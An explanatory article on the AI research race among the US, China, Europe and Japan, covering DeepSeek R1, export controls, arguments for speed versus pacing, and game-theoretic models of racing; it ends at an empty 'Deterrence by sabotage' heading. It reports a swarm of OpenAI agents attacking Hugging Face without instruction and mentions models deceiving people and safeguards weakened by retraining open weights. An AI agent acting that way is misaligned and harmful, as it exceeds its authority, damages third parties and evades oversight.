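# The AI research race among the United States, China, Europe and Japan, and its effect on safety and governance

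## What the four powers compete over, and how the rivalry began

The AI race is the competition among countries, and among the companies based in them, to develop and use the most advanced artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead, with Europe and Japan some way behind. The rivalry matters to AI safety because of the argument that the United States must not slow down, since China won't. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and takes AI risk very seriously, disputes this argument. Whether it holds depends largely on facts such as how far behind the trailing country is and what keeps it there.

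### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Making one takes researchers, data and compute. The researchers design the model and work out how to train it, and the data is mostly text. Compute is the computing power, mostly in specialised chips, that developers use to train a model and then run it for users.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means adjusting them. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that it predicts the next piece of text better. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) using 2,048 Nvidia chips for a little under two months. Post-training then turns this predictor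 of text into a model that follows instructions and reasons through problems. The developer first trains the model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well.

When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. It can keep the file private and sell access to the model, as the leading American companies mostly do with their best models. Or it can release the file as open weights, as most of the leading Chinese companies do, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

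An openly released model can lack some of its developer's safeguards, because they sit outside the weights. DeepSeek's own chat service runs a separate filter over risky conversations, but people who download the model have to build their own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its R1 model, reports a score of 89.3% on the HarmBench safety test with the filter and 35.0% without it. Many of the failures were copyright cases, such as printing song lyrics on request, so the lower score probably overstates the danger of the unfiltered model. But DeepSeek's researchers warn that users can retrain a public model and weaken its built-in protections.

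### Four things "the race" can mean

People who talk about winning the AI race often mean different contests, and the same country doesn't lead all of them.

- One contest is over the most capable model. The usual measure here is the capability gap: how many months pass before the best Chinese model scores as well as the best American model did.
- Another is over the strongest research base, meaning the people, publications and methods from which the next models come. According to Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, the United States is home to the most AI researchers and developers, while China leads in the number of publications and in citations.
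- A third is over the widest use across an economy. The United States does surprisingly badly on one measure of this. Lynch puts it 24th in the world for the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3%, against 61% in Singapore. China installs more industrial robots than any other country.
- The last is over military advantage: better intelligence analysis, faster decisions, autonomous weapons and vehicles. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, argue that China has a structural edge in turning commercial technology into military capability, because American security agencies buy slowly and often see new models late.

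Other writers divide the competition differently. Kahl and Mitre count five races, adding the contest to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, counts three: reaching the frontier, spreading AI through the economy and finding uses for it.

Analysts disagree about whether a lead in frontier AI decides the rest of the competition. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, treats the contest between the United States and China as first-past-the-post, decided by model quality, compute and talent. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) argues instead that an edge in one area does not automatically carry over to the others, and that each country could end up ahead in different areas. The two countries may also have different goals.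 Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out that Chinese developers, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, talk less than American ones about AI that matches humans at nearly everything, and put more effort into efficiency, adoption and robotics.

Most of what follows concerns the most capable model and the research base behind it. A pause in frontier development, or a rule about testing before release, would directly affect both, but it would have much less effect on how many factories use last year's models.

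### From Japan to China

Japan was the first rival to alarm the others. In 1982 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, a ten-year plan to build machines for artificial intelligence. The machines were to run many processors in parallel and use logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer derives answers from them. The target was between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 for an ordinary workstation at the time. Foreign governments took the plan seriously because Japanese companies had already done very well in consumer electronics and cars.

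The United States and Europe responded quickly to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The US Department of Defense started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and American firms formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. The European Commission launched its ESPRIT programme the same year. Britain, which Japan had invited to take part in the Fifth Generation project, set up its own Alvey Programme instead. Japan spent a little under ¥57 billion on the project, about $320 million. The Strategic Computing Initiative alone cost $1 billion, roughly three times as much.

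The Japanese machines failed commercially. General-purpose computers improved so quickly that they overtook the specialised hardware, and logic programming never became the practical basis for AI that the planners had hoped for. The project still trained a generation of researchers and advanced its own branch of computer science. It offers some insight into the present rivalry, but the comparison is limited because governments in the 1980s were reacting to Japan's plan and reputation, while today's Chinese models already exist and anyone can test them.

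China's rivalry with the United States also began with a plan, a 2017 national strategy that aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030. The most important American response came on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls (government limits on sales abroad) on advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), cites the use of high-end chips in military applications as a reason. Developers train frontier models on the same kind of chips, so the controls also became the main American means of influencing who could build the best model. They drew in other countries too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes Japan and the Netherlands, which both make chip equipment, as unwilling entrants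 to the contest.

### DeepSeek's R1

Many people in the West first took Chinese AI seriously in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek compared R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, the reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. On a 2024 mathematics competition for American school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 scored 79.2%. The two were also close on competitive programming. R1 was behind on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.7%) and well behind on recall of facts (30.1% against 47.0%).

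DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult, so it did not test R1 and o1 side by side. But R1 also did well in an independent comparison on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from unnamed models. On 24 January it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the ranking that corrects for style. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them.

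The method was probably as important as the scores. DeepSeek began with the pre-trained version of V3, its model of the month before, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a definite result or code that must pass tests. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and each answer got a reward *r* according to whether it was correct and in the right format. The training procedure then compared every answer with the others in its group:

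advantage = (*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

It made answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely, and repeated this for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, without any human-written solutions to imitate. This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added rounds of training on worked examples and human preferences to get R1. Competitors learned that a model could gain reasoning ability from hard questions and a reliable checker, and DeepSeek had published the method. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter, also mentions indications that DeepSeek had help from distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case o1.

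The widely reported training cost of about $6 million is for V3, not R1, and is an estimate based on chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a separate figure, on the same assumption, for the additional training that R1 required.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3 extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
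| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| R1-Zero and R1, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |
| Sum | 2,935,000 | $5.870 million |

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its cost figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. The figure is a sum of chip rental costs, so it also excludes salaries. V3's post-training drew on an earlier model of the R1 type, and the breakdown does not list the cost of training that model. The newspaper comparison, which put DeepSeek's spending at 3% to 5% of o1's reported development cost, therefore counted only the final training run on DeepSeek's side.

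DeepSeek's reported figure looks credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for training cost to V3's size and data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore fits the usual relation between compute and model size, but DeepSeek used its compute well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) offers a fairer comparison with Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta that took 30.8 million chip-hours and performed no better. Much of the saving probably comes from V3's design. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, while Llama uses all 405 billion, about eleven times as many.

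DeepSeek had come close to the frontier despite the chip controls, using H800 chips, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. But its chief executive had already said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. The controls could still have held the company back, because efficient methods also get more out of a larger supply of chips.

Investors took the news as bad for chip sellers. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, erasing $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. The Nasdaq index fell by 3.1%. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said R1 was AI's Sputnik moment, after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

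Some observers immediately doubted that the panic was justified. Nusca's newsletter carried the argument that cheaper models would raise total demand for chips, because companies would find many more uses for them. Spending since then is more consistent with that argument than with the sell-off. Lynch reports that corporate investment in AI worldwide rose by 130% in 2025. The belief that China had caught up has proved only partly right. Lynch writes that R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and that by March 2026 the best American model was ahead by just 2.7%. The gap looks wider when measured in time. Almost two years after R1, 80,000 Hours still puts it at about six months.

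### Where the four stand in late 2026

The United States has the most capable models and by far the most compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that it has received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. China has received about 10% of the world's new computing power, yet its best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier, and most of its leading companies give their models away. Europe is well behind both in frontier models, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, which gives the Dutch government a direct say in what China can build. Japan, which set off the first AI race, is also far from the frontier, and some of its developers now build on models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek.

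## The view that the United States must stay ahead

Many Americans think a lead of about half a year over China is uncomfortably short, but they disagree about what to do with it. David Sacks, the technology investor who served as President Trump's AI czar, argues that the United States can't accept safety rules that delay it by months, a position that leads to light regulation at home. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, wants to widen the lead and use some of that time to make AI safe. That would mean stricter rules for American developers and tighter limits on what Chinese companies can buy or copy.

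### Why it might matter who is ahead

Both arguments assume that an authoritarian government with the best AI would be very dangerous. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition with China, gives the reasons. Repressive governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and punishment, and powerful AI could do much of this work instead. An army could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. AI could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and AI itself, so a small lead might grow into a large one.

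Anthropic's best example is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026. Mythos can find weaknesses in software and chain them together without human help. The makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. In this case a lead of a few months is valuable because defenders can repair their software before attackers have an equally good model.

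It is less clear that a lead in AI models would decide the overall balance of power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination, when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Anthropic concedes that the competition has no finish line and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster. A country that falls a few months behind could therefore catch up, unless AI speeds up its own development so much that the leader can't be caught. Anthropic expects something like this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and increasingly use their models to build the next ones.

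### Speed as safety

The speed argument became official policy in July 2025 with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has "Winning the Race" on its cover. The plan's premise is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In his opening statement, Trump calls unchallenged American dominance a national security imperative. If that is right, a rule that slows American developers is a security risk, even when its purpose is safety.

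In June 2026, Sacks argued against "an FDA for AI", referring to the American agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts," he said in an interview covered in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A three-month approval process for AI models would use up between a third and a half of that lead if Chinese developers continued at full speed, and less if they slowed down too.

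Sacks acknowledges some risks. In the same interview, he said Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon and that he was open to evidence of other problems. He would also accept a single set of federal rules in place of a patchwork of state laws. His main fear is an overreaction. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he called the pessimistic view of AI a "self-inflicted injury" and was worried by proposals such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed halt to data-centre construction.

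Trump holds a similar view. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, discusses Trump's position alongside Amodei's call for slower development and quotes Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". On 19 November 2026, Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, that superintelligence, his term for advanced AI, was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed very careful management. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* also reports that he refused to accept "any form of globalist regulation" or anything else that would stifle the technology. He presumably wants American officials and companies to manage the bad elements themselves.

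The argument for speed seems to depend on a small US lead over China, but Sacks has drawn much the same conclusion as his estimate of that lead has grown. In June 2025 he put it at three to six months and warned against excessive regulation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). A year later he put it at six to nine months and gave the same warning. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) describes him repeating the warning in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place in a ranking of front-end coding. Sacks could fairly reply that all of these leads are short, but in these remarks he doesn't say how long a lead would be enough for the United States to make a safety test mandatory.

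Selling China better chips also seems strange if every month counts. 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks, as AI czar, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. It also cites a New York Times finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while shaping policy. Sacks answers that ethics officials signed off, though the waivers came from the White House's own lawyers. His investments are a good reason to check the argument carefully, though they don't make it wrong.

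There are two reasonable defences of the chip sales. The first is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia chips arguably strengthen the American ecosystem, which matters if the largest ecosystem sets the standards. In Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025), Sacks said he was a China hawk who wanted the United States to win. The second is that Washington has to worry about retaliation. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Beijing could further restrict rare earths, which American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. But both defences weaken the claim that every month is decisive. A government that will trade some of its AI lead for market share or minerals could presumably trade some for safety too.

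### A lead as time to spend

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the lead-time argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to transform military power, so he wanted the United States to control it. He also saw a lead as a margin for safety, because a country two years ahead could spend some of that time on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), while a country two months ahead would have no time to spare.

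The fullest version comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay he published in September. He calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier models without stopping it. The first part of his argument is about why extra time would help:

1. AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI, and this process could outrun developers' ability to understand and control their models.
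2. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.
3. Researchers can now make good use of a delay. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Today's models do show such behaviour, so researchers can study it directly.
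4. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would therefore greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, with outside evaluators working inside each company to check that it keeps its promises. But Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes his warning that if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". If the United States leads by seven months, a one-year slowdown would leave China five months ahead, assuming that Chinese developers kept up their present speed.

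So Amodei concludes that the lead should be as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he supports: restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and against renting chips in overseas data centres, better protection against model theft, and safeguards against unauthorised distillation. These measures have an advantage over building faster because they hold back the follower without speeding up the leader. Qian notes that the United States could also widen the gap through recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI), the process Amodei most wants to slow.

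Amodei also thinks that widening the lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits. He would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a joint speed limit on recursive self-improvement. But he expects dangerous swarms in 6 to 12 months, so any slowdown meant to prevent them would have to use up some of the lead the United States already has.

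Anthropic adds that a close race makes developers less careful. If Chinese companies are just behind, American ones will feel more pressure to release models before taking prudent safety measures, and governments will hesitate to regulate. On this view, a longer lead makes safety rules easier to pass and easier to follow. Anthropic would also gain commercially from measures against distillation, which Chinese companies use to copy its models, so its argument deserves the same scrutiny as Sacks's.

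Amodei and Trump agree that China must not catch up, but Amodei, who wants American AI to slow down, favours a tougher policy towards China. According to NDTV's comparison, Trump has kept controls on the most advanced chips but is open to selling China Nvidia's H200. His administration has also refrained from sanctioning companies that distil American models.

Both the speed argument and the lead-time argument assume that China wouldn't slow down if the United States did. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions this, estimating that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind, about twice as far as they are now, if their developers couldn't follow American advances so closely. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones have fewer new models and methods to learn from. An American delay would then partly delay China too, so slowing down for a year would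 shorten the American lead by less than a year.

### How large a lead is enough?

Some people in Washington wanted the United States to have a bigger lead before any slowdown. When Qian asked them how big a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. Qian thinks the policies they supported imply "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

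Anthropic has come closer to giving a figure. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they cut off China's illicit access to chips and models. This happens to match the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment work. But Anthropic describes it as a lead worth having, not as a point at which American companies should start slowing down. The United States also couldn't use the whole lead to slow down and still stay ahead. If China didn't slow at all, the United States would need an 18-month lead to slow down by a year and remain six months in front.

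More modest precautions would need much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposes that a company that develops a significantly more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its future models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model from his group, the AI Futures Project, to estimate that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are median results with a lot of uncertainty.

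| Amount of time | Months |
|---|---|
| Current American lead, according to ChinaTalk | 6–7 |
| Current American lead, according to Sacks (Fox Business) | 6–9 |
| Delay from a 60–90 day waiting period, according to Lifland | 2–5 |
| Extra time that Amodei wants for alignment work | 12–24 |
| Lead that Anthropic thinks possible | 12–24 |

The United States could probably keep its lead through the waiting period even if China didn't slow down at all, but not through the extra year or two. This suggests a good reply to Qian's objection, namely that a country can spend two months on something useful without knowing how large a lead would be enough for everything. Amodei seems to accept this. Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei thinks the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If so, the United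 States doesn't need to wait for a wider lead before starting.

Companies might still choose not to use their lead for safety. Anthropic has begun with an experimental waiting period of 14 days. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, which he calls "non-negligible". Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. Anthropic has at least accepted a real delay before any law required it, but the delay is tiny compared with the year or two in Amodei's first essay.

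Lifland's deeper objection to the lead-time argument is that he thinks making the risks very small will take many years of slowdown, far more than any lead the United States has or is likely to get. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. He would fall back on something like Amodei's plan only if China seemed determined to race regardless. The United States would then develop AI as slowly as it could without losing.

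## The view that racing is the greater danger

Many researchers think the race itself is more dangerous than a Chinese victory, the main outcome that advocates of staying ahead want to avoid. Racing gives each competitor a reason to skip precautions, and an accident with very powerful AI could harm everyone, whoever caused it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts this argument into a small mathematical model.

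### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and each knows how capable the other is. Each team chooses a level of safety effort, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is its capability minus *s*. The team with the higher score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

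Each team gives its own safe win a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0, whoever causes it. It values a safe win by its rival at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 therefore doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a disaster.

The more capable team would like to take full precautions and still win, but the follower may be able to overtake it by taking fewer. The follower compares two options:

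1. It can let the leader win. The outcome is then safe with probability *s*, and the follower values a safe outcome at 1 − *e*, so it expects (1 − *e*) × *s*.
2. It can overtake. To do so it must cut its own safety effort to just below *s* − lead, so it wins and expects about *s* − lead.

Overtaking pays if *s* − lead is greater than (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* greater than lead / *e*. The leader can therefore afford

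*s* = lead / *e*

and no more, or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety effort is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win by cutting its own safety effort to 0.2, but winning that way is worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (half of 0.4). If the leader raised its safety effort to 0.6, the follower could win with an effort just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 from letting the leader win.

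| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

Doubling the lead reduces the danger as much as halving the enmity does. This supports both those who want the United States further ahead and those who want better relations with China, since a longer lead and less enmity each allow for more safety.

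By the same formula, Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead is correct only if the follower thinks losing is as bad as a catastrophe, which is an enmity of 1. Suppose full precautions would take 30 months, so that a lead of 0.2 is six months. With an enmity of 1, the United States could spend exactly those six months on safety. With an enmity of 0.5, it could spend twelve, because China would also fear a disaster and would have to run a large risk to get in front.

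Enmity in this calculation is the follower's, so it depends on how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory. Measures that lengthen the American lead might also increase that dread. In the last row of the table, the lead and the enmity both grow by half and the risk stays the same. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, which is probably the right question for anyone who wants a longer lead. The model can't predict that reaction, and its percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity on this scale.

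### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also studied larger races and teams that know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum. A high maximum means that skill counts for more than skipping precautions, and this always makes the race safer. With a maximum of 2 and an enmity of 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
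|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take big risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The number of teams matters because the United States has several frontier developers competing with one another as well as with China. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues with a similar result, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

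Armstrong and colleagues also find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because no team can then tell whether cutting corners would help it. Teams that know they are closely matched have the strongest reason to cut corners. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

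### Changing the assumptions

In this model the higher score always wins, only the winner can cause a disaster, safety always reduces speed, and a disaster harms everyone equally. Later researchers have relaxed all of these assumptions.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. They add a measure of decisiveness, or how reliably a better score wins. A competitor with a score advantage of 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the leader's safety effort approaches its lead divided by enmity, so the original formula is a special case of theirs.

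They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety does more to improve the chance of winning. In their main simulation, openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, openness mainly shows weak competitors that they have no reason to gamble.

Some who hold this view cite the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb. They spent heavily to finish it sooner and later went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

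A lead in AI doesn't look very decisive at the moment, since Chinese developers stay close behind and a new model rarely stays ahead for long. It would become much more decisive if self-improving AI put the leader out of reach. Racing would then be more dangerous, but the case for staying ahead would also be at its strongest.

The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster understates the danger. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to one of several close competitors, none of which had won the race. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, the danger rises when the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster. Each side benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer, and the loser is likely to be the less careful of the two.

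Safety doesn't always slow development either. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, in which progress and safety research complement each other. The danger may remain even then, because competitors can respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. The model also gives a reason to doubt that a longer lead is always better. A wider gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, because a hostile follower that is far behind may decide to gamble.

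Not every AI accident would harm everyone equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) models how competitors' behaviour evolves and assumes that the risk falls only on those who skip precautions. This assumption probably fits a failed product better than a swarm of agents loose on the internet. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume instead that a disaster would harm everyone but that some governments would care less about it, and suggest that autocracies might. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. They base the suggestion about autocracies on research into military casualties, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese officials regard AI accidents.

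*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also became more careless after their opponent made a careless move. Players in a game have much less to lose than governments, but the result suggests that competition can make people take risks they would otherwise avoid.

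### Two kinds of dilemma

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes this argument and rejects it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly everything. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman argue that the contest over superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country most wants both to hold back and races only because it fears the other will race. The table ranks the outcomes for one country, with 4 as the best.

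| Outcome for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions that usually support racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments care most about survival. They argue that, on these assumptions, a race would greatly increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. If the technology is that powerful, a country shouldn't want to rush recklessly to build it, and its rivals might attack before it finished.

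The worked example from *Racing to the Precipice* shows when this view would be right. If both teams took full precautions, the leader would win safely. Its expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5, so both have good reason to make an agreement. But once the leader is fully safe, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected value from 0.5 to almost 0.8. The follower would therefore be tempted to cheat unless its enmity was below 0.2 or the leader could check what it was doing.

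A country is tempted to race when it thinks a rival's victory would do more harm than the added risk of disaster. Someone who thinks losing to China would be half as bad as a catastrophe could accept almost a 50% chance of catastrophe to avoid losing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of officials who reason this way and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seems unacceptable. It adds that racing would take time and resources away from safety research, make joint research harder and encourage secrecy.

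The trust dilemma therefore depends on governments believing the risk is very high. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But a government that thinks the danger is small would still see a prisoner's dilemma, and most of Sacks's and Trump's remarks suggest that they see one.

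*Against racing to AGI* makes a further objection that doesn't require such a high estimate of the risk. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a country that speeds up gets a smaller lead than it expected and a more dangerous rival.

### The harm done by race talk

Talking about a race may also help start one. In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, even before anyone was seriously racing. They wanted researchers to describe it in ways that encouraged cooperation.

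American companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on work with Ó hÉigeartaigh. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post to tell Trump that America must win "the AI war". Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

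Officials use the race argument directly against safety measures. Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the race model, the follower reasons this way, although Hegseth speaks for the country in front. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also promoted it as a way to stop China gaining the advantage.

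It is harder to show that the rhetoric caused the policies. The Trump administration favours light regulation in general and might have removed Biden's reporting rules even without competition from China. Companies have commercial reasons to promote the idea of a race, but people also use it to support policies that some companies dislike, such as export controls. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* goes too far in calling the China threat only a performance to justify an unpopular data-centre boom. Chinese models are close behind American ones, even if American companies benefit from saying so.

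A more careful criticism is that talk of a race makes people overestimate their rivals. Qian thinks many Americans mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, argue that people preoccupied with who is winning fail to ask basic questions.

The missile race of the 1950s shows how damaging an overestimate of a rival can be. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of them as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly in response. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. An accurate public count might have prevented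 much of this buildup, which is a good reason to measure the AI gap carefully and publish the results.

### Deterrence by sabotage

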